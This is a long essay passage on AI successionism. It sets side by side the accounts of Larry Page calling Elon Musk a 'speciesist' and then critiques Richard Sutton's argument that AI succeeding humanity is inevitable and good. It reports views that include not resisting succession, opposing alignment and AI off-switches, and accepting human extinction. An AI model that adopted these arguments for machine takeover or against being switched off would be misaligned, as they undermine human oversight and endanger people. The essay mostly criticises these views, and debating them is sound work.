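Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of an AI safety non-profit, was a guest at the party. He had dinner with Page and then watched the argument, which he described two years later in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). He disagreed with Page but had little motive to make Page's position sound worse than it was, because he liked him and wrote that Page might go down in history as the most influential human ever.

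*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a long *New York Times* story, draws on more than 80 interviews, including two with people who had attended the party. It does not name them, so one may have been Tegmark or even Musk. Its phrase "digital utopia" also resembles "digital utopianism", Tegmark's label for Page's position, so the story may not be fully independent of the book.

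Walter Isaacson gave a third version in his biography of Musk. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson 2023), an excerpt from the book, names no source for the exchange, but it was probably Musk, who gave Isaacson long interviews. Musk's lawyers repeated the story in the *Complaint* (2024) that opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI. They quoted a passage in which Isaacson had summarised Musk's argument and presented it as Musk's words to Page, so the complaint cannot confirm the biography.

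Musk testified on 28 April 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California, at the trial of his later suit against OpenAI. The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026) reports that he said the conversation took place at Page's home. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that he said it happened in 2015.

| Account | Probable source | Date and place | Page's position | Word used |
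|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Eyewitness | 18 July 2015, party in Napa Valley | Digital life is the natural and desirable next step | "specieist" |
| Metz and colleagues | Interviews, two with guests | July 2015, Musk's 44th birthday party, Napa Valley | Humans merge with machines; many intelligences compete and the best win | "specieist" |
| Isaacson | Musk | 2013, Musk's birthday party, Napa Valley | Machines overtaking humans would be the next stage of evolution | "specist" |
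| Complaint by Musk | Musk, in Isaacson's wording | 2013, no place given | As in Isaacson | "specist" |
| Testimony, as reported by The Ringer and Roytburg | Musk | 2015, Page's home | Human extinction would be fine if AI survived | "species-ist" or "specieist" |

The accounts agree that Musk warned of the dangers of AI and that Page was unworried and accused him of bias towards humans. The argument is much more likely to have happened in 2015 than in 2013. Tegmark gives the exact day and wrote within two years of it, while Isaacson's book appeared a decade after the party he describes. The friendship also seems to have been intact until 2015. Fortune (2023) quotes Page joking, in a 2015 biography of Musk, that Musk would e-mail to ask for a bed for the night. According to Metz and colleagues, the two stopped speaking soon after the party.

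Isaacson's order of events is doubtful on another point. He describes the only meeting of a Google "safety council", held at SpaceX, before he describes Musk's meeting with President Obama in May 2015, and presents Musk's approach to Obama as a response to the council meeting. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller reprint of the *Times* story, dates what appears to be the same council meeting to 14 August 2015.

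Isaacson writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to hear, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and that he tried to stop the sale. If the quarrel took place in 2015, it cannot explain that attempt. But the two men may well have had the same argument more than once. Isaacson describes late-night conversations about AI at Page's house, and Musk may now be confusing several of them. That would explain how the scene moved from a party to Page's home, even though Musk had told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that "there were witnesses", as The Christian Post reports.

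The accounts also differ in wording, which matters more for judging what Page believed. In court, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans, and that Page had answered "that will be fine as long as AI survives". None of the earlier accounts contains this answer. Musk's own earlier versions were milder. He told Carlson that Page thought "all consciousness should be treated equally, whether that is digital or biological", according to Business Insider. In July 2024 he told the psychologist Jordan Peterson that, "if I'm not misspeaking", Page expected everyone eventually to upload their minds to computers, as Benzinga reports. Tegmark's account is better evidence of Page's view, because Musk's harshest version is also his latest, and he gave it in a lawsuit in which he was presenting himself as humanity's defender.

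A remark Page made about Mars is weak evidence that he did care whether humanity survived. In a 2014 interview at a TED event, which *Fortune* also quotes, he said that Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", and added, "That's a worthy goal." This was a friendly remark about a friend's company and hardly a considered philosophy, but Page would have had little reason to call the goal worthy if he didn't care about humanity's survival.

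### Page's view at second hand

In Tegmark's account, Page saw digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos. He thought things would almost certainly turn out well if people gave digital minds their freedom and did not try to stop or enslave them. This comes close to making all three successionist claims. "Natural" suggests that the step would come anyway, "desirable" that it would be an improvement, and the advice not to stop digital minds is a form of the non-resistance claim.

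Page also argued that life ought to spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that it could do so only in digital form. The second claim is plausible, since machines don't need air or food and can last through a journey of thousands of years. But the argument supports only creating digital life and sending it into space, not displacing the people who stay on Earth, unless the machines need the Earth as well.

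Metz and colleagues' version adds that Page foresaw many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best winning. A later *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, turned his position into the slogan "let the best minds win". If "best" means best at getting resources, the prediction is almost true by definition and gives no reason to favour the winners. If it means wisest or happiest, the prediction needs an explanation of why such minds would also be good at competing. Moravec had the same difficulty when he let Darwinian selection decide among his machines.

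Page reportedly also expected humans to merge with machines. In that case, some of the competing minds would once have been human, so AI would not simply replace people. Musk's summary for Peterson, which includes uploaded minds, is similar. Merging would make Page's optimism easier to understand, since he and his friends would be part of the digital future. There is no record of whether he expected everyone to merge, or thought it would matter if some people refused.

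Page does not seem to have thought that a good digital future was certain, either. According to Tegmark, his main worries were that "AI paranoia" would delay it and that the military might take AI over. These worries imply that he believed human decisions affect when succession comes and what form it takes. He wanted people to resist military control of AI, but he dismissed the kind of bad outcome that worried Musk.

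Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark does not report an answer, which matters because the two men may have had little to disagree about if Page was right. A digital future that keeps what people value might suit them both. But if Page was wrong, the danger was there whether or not Musk was a speciesist.

### Musk's story of how OpenAI began

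Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes Musk's testimony: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'". He said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and arrived at an open-source non-profit. The timing fits if the quarrel took place in 2015. A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups. OpenAI began later that year.

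But Musk had feared AI for years before Page's insult. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, warned him in 2012 that superintelligent machines might dispose of humanity, and Musk then invested in DeepMind partly to keep watch on it. In 2013 he tried to stop Page from acquiring the company, and he later held dinners to discuss how to counter Google. Page's insult may have hardened his resolve, but it cannot have been the origin of OpenAI. Musk has also been inconsistent about whose idea OpenAI was. His lawyers wrote in the 2024 complaint that Altman had approached him with the proposal, but in 2026 he testified, "I came up with the idea".

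Musk has given two explanations for the end of the friendship. He told Carlson that the word "speciesist" was "the last straw". He later testified in court that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher, from Google to OpenAI. The second explanation is an ordinary business grievance and has nothing to do with the moral status of machines.

Witnesses at the trial also gave evidence that Musk wanted more from OpenAI than safety. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and one of the defendants, testified that in 2017 Musk demanded a majority stake and said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. "In the end, he needed full control", Brockman said, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). Altman, another defendant, testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla and wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after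 his death, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports.

Both men had an interest in making Musk look greedy. But before Musk sued, Metz and colleagues had reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that in late 2017 he planned to take over the laboratory and turn it into a commercial operation linked to Tesla. Musk also acknowledged in court that his AI company, xAI, is a for-profit business, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The judge called it ironic that he was building such a company despite the risks he described.

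None of this proves that Musk's fear was insincere. A man who believes that AI could kill everyone, and who trusts himself more than others, may want to control it for that reason. The verdict did not settle the question either. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS.

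### What speciesism means

Page's word, "speciesist", comes from animal ethics. Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined "speciesism" in 1970 in a leaflet he distributed in Oxford. He modelled it on "racism" and argued that a difference of species, like a difference of race, cannot by itself justify making a creature suffer. The philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He based his case against speciesism on the principle of equal consideration of interests, which holds that equally strong interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.

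Giving beings' interests equal weight can still mean treating them differently. In one of Singer's examples, a slap that a horse would barely feel is worse when given to a baby because the baby suffers more, but a blow that hurt the horse as much would be equally bad. Singer also held that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests at all, so kicking a stone does not wrong it.

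The threshold does not depend on flesh, so the principle applies unchanged to machines. Singer accepted this in a 2009 article with Agata Sagan, in which they argued that a robot with feelings would have moral claims. If a conscious machine can suffer as much as a person, discounting its suffering because it is made of silicon is as wrong as discounting a pig's because of its species. Page was right to that extent, and anyone who would mistreat conscious machines merely because they are machines deserves his criticism.

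But the principle requires the machines to be conscious, and Page's reported views on consciousness are hard to reconcile. In Isaacson's account, he asks why consciousness in a machine would not be "just as valuable", which is the question an opponent of speciesism should ask. But Tegmark recalls that over dinner Page called the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious a red herring. He may have meant only that an unconscious machine can be as powerful as a conscious one, which is true and matters for safety. If he was talking about value, the remark would undercut his charge against Musk, since a machine without experiences has no interests for anyone to discount.

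If machines were conscious, giving their interests less weight just because they were not human would make Musk a speciesist. He seemed happy to accept the label. In Isaacson's version, he replies, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". But someone who gave machines' interests full weight could still want safeguards to stop them from replacing people, as Musk did, because people's interest in staying alive also counts in full. A future in which machines kill or dispossess people would have to be very good for the machines before an impartial judge could begin to approve of it.

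Singer's principle also counts against the view that a superintelligence may take the Earth from people because it is more intelligent. In *Animal Liberation*, he argued that humans may not exploit animals merely because humans are more intelligent, and he cited Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over other people. The same argument applies to minds more intelligent than humans.

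Successionists can find more support in Singer's views on killing. He does not think all lives are equally valuable, and he holds that killing a self-aware being with plans is usually worse than killing one that lives from moment to moment. If richer mental lives are worth more, a machine's life might be worth more than a human's. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he also wrote that creating a new happy animal might make up for painlessly killing another, if the one killed had no sense of its own future. He thought this could not make up for killing a self-aware being, because a new being does not satisfy the dead one's wish to go on living. On this view people now alive would be irreplaceable, though Singer's later move to hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, weakens this protection.

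Future generations have no such protection, because people who do not yet exist have no wish to go on living. If the last humans died of old age and machines with happier lives took their place, Singer would find it much harder to say who had been wronged. Robin Hanson, Derek Shiller and Matthew Barnett have since made impartial arguments for replacement that address this question. Such arguments need a theory of which populations are better than others, and the charge of speciesism alone does not provide one.

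### Williams's aliens and Singer's answer

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended the attitude that Musk admitted to. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he argued that people can care specially about humans without believing that humans matter most to the universe. He thought the universe has no point of view from which anything matters. Humans are important to humans, in his view, and people don't need to prove anything more before acting on that.

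Williams denied that this makes the preference a prejudice like racism. A racist pressed for reasons tends to say that the other race is stupid or dangerous, because skin colour alone is no reason to treat anybody badly. But "She is a human being" works as a reason for helping somebody, and most people feel no need to add to it. Williams also distrusted the impartial observer whom utilitarians imagine, who feels all the suffering in the world at once. He suggested that if people could feel that much suffering, they would want to annihilate the planet, and he took this as evidence against using such an observer as a guide.

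He then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who arrive on Earth and conclude that this part of the universe will never be better until they remove its human inhabitants. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning persuasive and want to help them. Williams thought that only one question would then remain: "Which side are you on?" He argued that loyalty to humanity is an ethical idea in its own right and doesn't need an impartial justification. He did not claim to refute the aliens on their own terms.

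Singer replied in *Peter Singer Under Fire* (2009), a collection of his critics' essays with his answers. He pointed out that people ask which side someone is on in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to make doubt look like treason. He thought the right answer, both in those cases and with the aliens, was to side with whoever is acting rightly. He found it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the only way to avoid far greater injustice and misery, he thought people should overcome their loyalty to the species.

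Singer has the stronger argument about loyalty in general, since loyalty has so often led people to defend atrocities. But his concession does little to support successionism, because it applies only when nothing short of removing humanity would prevent something much worse. Page doesn't claim this about AI in any of the accounts. He reportedly thought that digital minds would do wonderful things, which is a reason to create them. Someone could therefore fully accept Singer's principle and still have taken Musk's side at Napa.

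Part of Williams's case also applies less clearly to machines. He argues that because animals cannot join a discussion about how humans should treat them, humans must always settle the question among themselves. An AI system that could argue for its own interests would be in a position closer to that of the people whom racists have excluded. Even so, a right to be heard would not entitle it to take humanity's place. Critics of successionism have since developed the preference for one's own kind into a fuller reply, in which they also insist on human consent.

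### The comparison before Page

The analogy between prejudice against machines and prejudice against people is older than Ryder's word. In 1964 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that discriminating against a robot for its hard body parts would be as silly as discriminating against a person for skin colour. The Transhumanist Declaration, a short manifesto that advocates of human enhancement wrote in 1998, supported "the well-being of all sentience", including that of artificial minds, humans and animals. Its signatories extended moral concern to machines without concluding that machines should replace anyone.

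Moravec and Land, who did expect machines to replace humans, made little use of the analogy. Tegmark places Page in a tradition going back to Moravec's *Mind Children*, but Moravec accepted bondage for his robots, the sort of treatment Page objected to when he spoke of enslaving digital minds. Land denied humans any special priority but showed no interest in fair treatment for machines.

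## Richard Sutton on why succession is inevitable and good

Six months before Page and Musk quarrelled in Napa Valley, Richard Sutton told a conference on the future of AI that many of those present were trying to make slavery work, with future machines more intelligent than people as the slaves. Page's views have reached the public only at second hand, but Sutton has defended succession in slides, lectures and interviews for more than a decade, so readers can check his reasoning step by step.

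Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta in Canada who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of software by reward. He received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. He thinks an intelligent being must have goals and learn from what happens when it acts. Large language models learn from what people have written, so he considers them a dead end. His case for succession would apply equally to a superintelligence that grew out of language models.

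### The slides of January 2015

Sutton gave the talk *Creating Human-level AI* (2015) in Puerto Rico, and Tegmark's non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, published the slides. His educated guess was a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it would never come. He argued that it is possible because, if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually reverse-engineer them and then improve on them with materials that evolution never had. He thought it about 90% likely to happen eventually, because each small advance pays for itself and there are too many independent actors for anyone to forbid or control the work. The one exception he named was humanity destroying itself first.

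Sutton's slides show his debt to Moravec. They twice include a graph, credited "figure by Hans Moravec, 1998", in which the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. Over twenty years that is growth by a factor of about 10,000, ten times what Moravec had assumed in 1989. Sutton's even-odds date of 2040 is also the year Moravec expected his last generation of robots to be complete, although the slides don't derive the date from the graph. Another slide extrapolated from the steady improvement of Go programs to predict a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. The error supports Sutton's general optimism about computing, but it also shows that extrapolating a smooth trend can be a poor way to predict a date.

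Sutton placed AI on a timeline that starts with the Big Bang. Since the first self-copying molecules appeared about 3.7 billion years ago, he argued, the Earth has been in an "age of replicators", in which the most prominent things are those that copy themselves. AI belongs to an "age of design", in which the most prominent things are designed. Sutton presented succession as a departure from evolution, rather than a continuation of it by other means as Moravec had, because a designer can make leaps that natural selection cannot and can try things much faster. He therefore did not need to assume, as Moravec sometimes did, that whatever natural selection favors is better. But he still expected AIs to compete with people as well as cooperate with them.

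Sutton ended the talk with what he called the hard problem, sharing power. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He argued that slavery is wrong and that it also fails in the long run because it makes enemies: "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries".

By that definition an aligned AI is not a slave. If its own goals lead it to help people, it isn't working against its will and has no obvious reason to become an adversary. Sutton's warning applies when people use force to restrain machines whose goals conflict with human goals, and anyone who works on alignment has reason to share it. It may still be wrong to design a mind to enjoy serving, as Moravec proposed to do with his robots, but that objection is about who may shape another being's will, while Sutton's slides are about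 coercion.

His alternative was to accept that AIs will not all be under human control and to treat them much like other people. He told his audience to lose their "sense of entitlement" and to include AIs in their "circle of empathy". He also said that "conventional humans" would inevitably become less important, and he called for social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to ensure a good outcome. He acknowledged in his slides that AIs will differ from people, and from one another, far more than people differ from one another. People share power partly because nobody is strong enough to do without everybody else. Sutton did not explain what would make a much stronger party continue to share it.

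### Three talks in 2023

In the spring and summer of 2023, Sutton gave three talks on the subject in six weeks. *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, a Korean blog post, summarises the first, a keynote at the Upper Bound conference in May. In the keynote, Sutton traced the fear of AI to human history. When tribes met, the stronger often enslaved or massacred the weaker, and people now expect the same between themselves and machines. He rejected the conclusion that people must therefore control AI for their own benefit alone, and predicted a richer and more interesting world. This is a plausible explanation of the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, since weaker tribes that expected a massacre were often right.

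The second talk opened a panel in Toronto in June. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define AI's goals. He argued that people with different aims manage to live together, so AI systems with their own aims might live among people as something like citizens. He excluded some systems, such as self-driving cars. He also warned that AIs that people kept in an inferior position might one day assert themselves as humanity's successors.

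Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, agreed with much of this but disliked the assumption that intelligence goes with dominance. He said that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. The claim is hard to accept unless extermination has to be deliberate. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has pointed out in this debate that humans have driven hundreds of species to extinction, largely by accident. The lack of malice makes no difference to a species that dies out because someone else wanted its habitat. The panellists also agreed that unforeseen downturns have interrupted technological progress before, so individual decisions can matter. If they can, it is harder to call succession inevitable.

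Sutton gave the third talk, "AI Succession", on 7 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In the Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely (2024) reports that Sutton said in July that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The first phrase very probably comes from Moravec, who wrote in *Robot* that the machines could rather quickly displace us from existence, and that he was less alarmed by this than many others were because he regarded the machines as humanity's progeny. Sutton had shown Moravec's work to audiences before, so he may well have been quoting him, though Lovely presents the words as Sutton's own. Moravec did not give similar advice against resisting in his articles, where he called for decades of taxes, laws and policing first.

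Sutton does not seem to object to the idea, whoever coined the phrase. He told Lovely, "Biological extinction, that's not the point", because humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

Lovely also describes a 2015 talk in which Sutton supposed that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad" if humans were not the last kind of intelligent being to exist. Lovely links to a point about half an hour into a recording. The Puerto Rico slides don't include this question, so Sutton either asked it there without a slide or asked it at another talk. *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존* reproduces a list of his talks that includes a likely candidate, a lecture to a university class on 10 September 2015 titled "The Future of Artificial Intelligence".

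Sutton began with AI killing everyone now alive, but then asked only about succession. A person can be content for another form of intelligence to follow humanity in a million years and still think it terrible for AI to kill everyone alive today.

### The argument in four steps

Sutton gave his fullest argument in September 2025, when Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an episode of the podcast that Dwarkesh Patel hosts, asked him about succession. It runs as follows:

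1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that there will be a succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". He called the four steps "clear and sure to happen". He was less confident in his 2015 slides, where he gave AI a 90% chance of arriving at all. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 66% chance.

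The statement about governments is true, but people can stop or steer one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton could reply, as he said in his slides, that AI offers too much value to too many independent actors. A country might hope to dominate the others with AI, which it could not hope to do by keeping its old refrigerants. The first step therefore gives a good reason to think restraint will be difficult, but succession is inevitable only if restraint is impossible.

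Sutton's campaign against restraint suggests that he doesn't think restraint is impossible either. At Upper Bound in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he objected to letters calling for a pause, to limits on computing power and to the aim of aligning AI with people's goals. He compared these to central control over people, such as calls to control speech, and said that fear drives both. If nobody can control AI centrally, there is less need to argue against trying. He might answer that a failed attempt would still do harm, but he would then have to compare that harm with the harm of doing nothing. He recommended "decentralized cooperation" between parties with different goals, and admitted that humans often "suck" at it.

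Sutton's second step seems likely to hold if researchers have enough time, but it claims more than his conclusion needs. Machines could gain power without anyone understanding how they think. Lovely notes that developers train deep-learning systems without really understanding how the results work, and Connor Leahy, an AI developer, told him that the process is "more like we're poking something in a Petri dish" than writing code. Changing "understand" to "build" in Sutton's second step makes his forecast more likely to come true. It also removes one of his main reasons for welcoming the result, which is that designers in the age of design understand what they make.

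There is little reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible, which supports the third step. Evolution could only build brains out of cells, and the birth canal and diet limited their size and energy use. Patel gave the example of Go, in which AlphaGo played better than any human, its successor AlphaZero beat AlphaGo every time, and further improvements followed. This shows that machines can keep improving after they reach human level. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example is weak evidence of how fast machines would improve at running a company or a country. Whether researchers will continue past human level depends on whether anyone stops them, which is the subject of the first step.

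The fourth step is the weakest, because the most intelligent people do not generally hold the most power. Wealth, birth, numbers, force and law also affect who has power, and Sutton told Patel that most of humanity has no say over who controls nuclear weapons. A defender could reply that people differ too little in intelligence for this to be a fair test, and that comparing humans with other animals is a better one, because the more intelligent species did take over.

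But humans did not gain power over animals through individual cleverness alone. Earlier in the same interview, Patel described anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out from scratch. People learn it by imitating their elders, who learned it from theirs. Sutton accepted the account but thought imitation was a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning. If Henrich is right, a species gains power by accumulating knowledge and working together. AIs might do both extremely well. Sutton imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to study different subjects and then takes what they learned back into its own mind.

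He also saw a danger in this, because the returning knowledge could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that might take over the mind that absorbed it. He expected protection against such corruption to become a major concern. Sutton thinks a superintelligence would be wise to distrust another mind, even a copy of itself, until it knew that mind's goals. People about to give machines power over their lives have at least as good a reason for the same caution.

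The fourth step also assumes something about what the machines will want. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Since money and power help with almost any goal, a being that is good at achieving goals will often be good at getting both. But computation is only part of that ability. A machine also needs access to factories, bank accounts and weapons, which people now control. And a machine that wanted to stay within limits people had set would use its intelligence to do so. So the step holds only if some powerful AIs have ambitions of their own and nobody manages to contain them. That may happen, and alignment researchers are trying to prevent it.

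### Successors who may be human

Even if all four steps are sound, humans could still have a place, because Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to people enhanced by AI. He has kept both possibilities open for years. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is chief scientific adviser, he urged Albertans in a 2022 keynote to aim at understanding intelligence well enough to create "(or become)" beings of greater intelligence. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, quotes him as saying that "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors", which makes enhanced people an intermediate stage. His 2015 remark about declining importance was also limited to "conventional humans", so it didn't rule out a role for other kinds of humans.

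Including enhanced humans makes the forecast much more likely to come true, because very different outcomes would satisfy it. In one, people improve their own minds, remain in charge and treat machines as tools. In another, machines rule and the last humans die out. Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect the second outcome more than the first. If only the first comes about, humanity will have changed but not been replaced. Calling both outcomes succession treats support for the much less controversial prediction that technology will go on changing people as support for the disputed one that machines will replace them.

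At most, the argument establishes control succession. It concerns resources and power, not experience, so it cannot support Sutton's remark to Lovely that consciousness can continue without biological humans.

His latest statements sound gentler. He discussed Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed, in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. An investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. Sutton answered, "I don't think that's true at all", and predicted a more exciting world for them. This is consistent with what he said in 2015, since people can lose importance without becoming irrelevant. It is also not good evidence that he has changed his mind, because he was introducing a new company to investors and mentioned in the interview that he had talked to them about investing that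 day.

### From inevitable to good

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out badly, and that he was only trying to be realistic and to ask how people should feel about it. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted people to steer what happens. Because Patel's position is consistent, the four steps do not imply that succession is desirable or that people should not resist it.

Elsewhere Sutton does draw the inference. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk he gave at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles in February 2026, he suggests that people can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, and that if they do, they should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability is no reason to embrace something. Courage is a virtue for dangerous situations, and if this one is dangerous, it matters a good deal how people prepare for it.

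Sutton gives better reasons in the interview with Patel. The first is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be the greatest success of that effort. This is a good reason to want the knowledge, but it does not settle how people should use it. On one of his 2015 slides, Sutton himself compared AI to splitting the atom, which he noted had led to both atomic power and atomic bombs.

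For his second reason, he asks people to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages, in which dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now to designed beings. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) shows that he used the last stage as half the title of his first large public talk after the Turing Award. People can already copy intelligence by having children, but they don't understand how it works. Once they do, they and their machines will be able to change it deliberately, and at speeds that reproduction doesn't allow. He thinks people should be proud to bring this about.

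Bernard Williams would have replied that the universe has no point of view and is not proud of anything. The list of stages gives only the order in which they came, so even a reader who disagrees with Williams needs some reason to think that later stages are better. A planet on which designed machines had killed everything else would fit the fourth stage as well as any other.

Sutton's approach to building AI also counts against his account of design. In 2015 he distinguished between designing a mind in detail and "meta-design", in which engineers choose only general principles and let computation and data determine the rest. He argued that meta-design always wins in the long run, an idea he made famous in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. But a mind built this way is designed only in outline. Its makers would understand the learning procedure, much as biologists understand natural selection,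 but they might understand very little of what the mind had learned or come to want. If Sutton is right about how to build a superintelligence, people will not have the understanding that makes his age of design attractive.

Sutton also invoked kinship, as Moravec had. He said that people can regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or regard them as strangers and be horrified, and that this "feels to me like a choice". If so, kinship gives people who choose to see AIs as strangers no reason to accept succession, and can only describe how those who have already accepted it might feel.

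### Patel's objections

Patel accepted the kinship but pointed out that the Nazis were human too. If people today knew that the next generation would be Nazis, he said, they would be very worried about handing power over to it. So even someone who considers AIs part of humanity can object to giving them power before anyone understands them.

Sutton did not dispute this. He answered that most people have never had much influence over what happens, and Faggella titled his podcast episode with Sutton *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. The answer confuses two kinds of control. An ordinary citizen may have no say in how the world is run and still live under humans who need other people's work and can be voted out, overthrown or at least outlived. She would lose all of that if the world were run by machines that needed nobody.

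Sutton added that attitudes to succession depend on how people feel about change. Those who think the present is good will be suspicious, whereas he considers the current situation "pretty bad" and is open to something new. Patel replied that someone living under the tsar in the 1900s might have been right that Russia needed change, but would still have been wise to ask what sort of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. Sutton conceded that people should try to make the future good. The worse the present is, the more it matters that whatever replaces it doesn't repeat or deepen its faults.

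Then he returned to the charge of entitlement he had made ten years earlier in Puerto Rico. He said people should avoid feeling that things must always go well for them because they were here first. He asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since others want it to go differently and conflict will follow. He advised people to work on their families and local goals.

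Sutton's objection has some merit, because attempts to fix the course of history for everyone have often ended badly, and nobody today knows enough to decide what the galaxy should be like in a million years. But a person can object to machines killing or dispossessing her without demanding a right to run the universe. People who build a superintelligence are also choosing a future for everyone else, and a far more drastic one than people who ask them to wait. If imposing a future on others is aggressive, Sutton's objection applies first to the builders.

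Patel then compared developing AI to raising children. He said parents overstep when they plan for a son to become president and a daughter to run Intel, but not when they try to give their children good values, and AI developers could do the same. "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Sutton asked. Patel thought not, but said people educate their children anyway. He suggested that an AI should at least be honest and refuse to take part in something that seems harmful.

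Sutton's question has less force than it seems, because his own theory leaves no neutral option. Earlier in the interview he said that without a goal there is no sense of right or wrong, better or worse, and in reinforcement learning an agent's goal is to earn reward. Somebody has to decide what earns it. A developer who declines to favour honesty because people disagree about values still builds an agent that pursues some goal, and the agent's effects on people will depend on that goal, which was chosen for other reasons.

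At the end, Sutton conceded that people might try to teach AIs general principles. He added his own condition that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called "a very important point". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view, because people can refuse a voluntary change, and he holds that succession will happen even if most of them do. He might mean that each person should be free to decide whether to be enhanced or to deal with AIs. That would protect people's private choices but not their position in a world where the most intelligent beings hold the power. He did not discuss what should happen if most people refused.

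Sutton has also used the comparison with children to argue against any means of turning AI off. He asked an interviewer, whose *Wall Street Journal* essay is excerpted on Slashdot, whether a parent would want a button that switches a child off for doing the wrong thing. No decent parent would want one, but parents do restrain children who are about to hurt someone, and police and courts restrain those who grow up to be dangerous. These restraints work because no child grows up to be stronger than everybody else combined. A machine might become that strong, and a switch could then be the only way to restrain it. Whether using the switch would wrong the machine depends partly on whether the machine is conscious.

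The interviewer also asked whether Sutton would be at peace with it if AIs decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe now but may not always be. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". That condition is demanding if "best" has its full meaning, but Singer's was stricter. In his answer to Williams, only the need to avoid far greater injustice and misery could justify removing humanity. Sutton would accept extinction for an improvement, which he measures at least partly by how interesting the universe is, though he doesn't say to whom.

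### What other senior researchers said

When Lovely asked Bengio about the views of Page and Sutton, Bengio said, "What they want, I think it's playing dice with humanity's future", and added that he personally thought it should be a crime. Asked what he wanted to outlaw, he named efforts to build AI systems that could overpower people and "have their own self-interest by design".

Sutton's research programme comes close to that description, since he wants agents that pursue their own reward, learn from their own experience and need no human supervisor. The two men therefore disagree about which machines anyone should build, and only partly about what such machines would do. In his remark about dice, Bengio denies that anybody may take the risk of a succession on behalf of everyone else, but he does not deny that it could turn out well. Sutton's first step is the obvious reply, since a law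 in one country does not bind the others, and Bengio does not explain how a worldwide ban would work in the passage that Lovely quotes. But difficulty of enforcement is a weak reason to give up on a prohibition, since laws against murder are worth keeping even though they do not prevent every murder.

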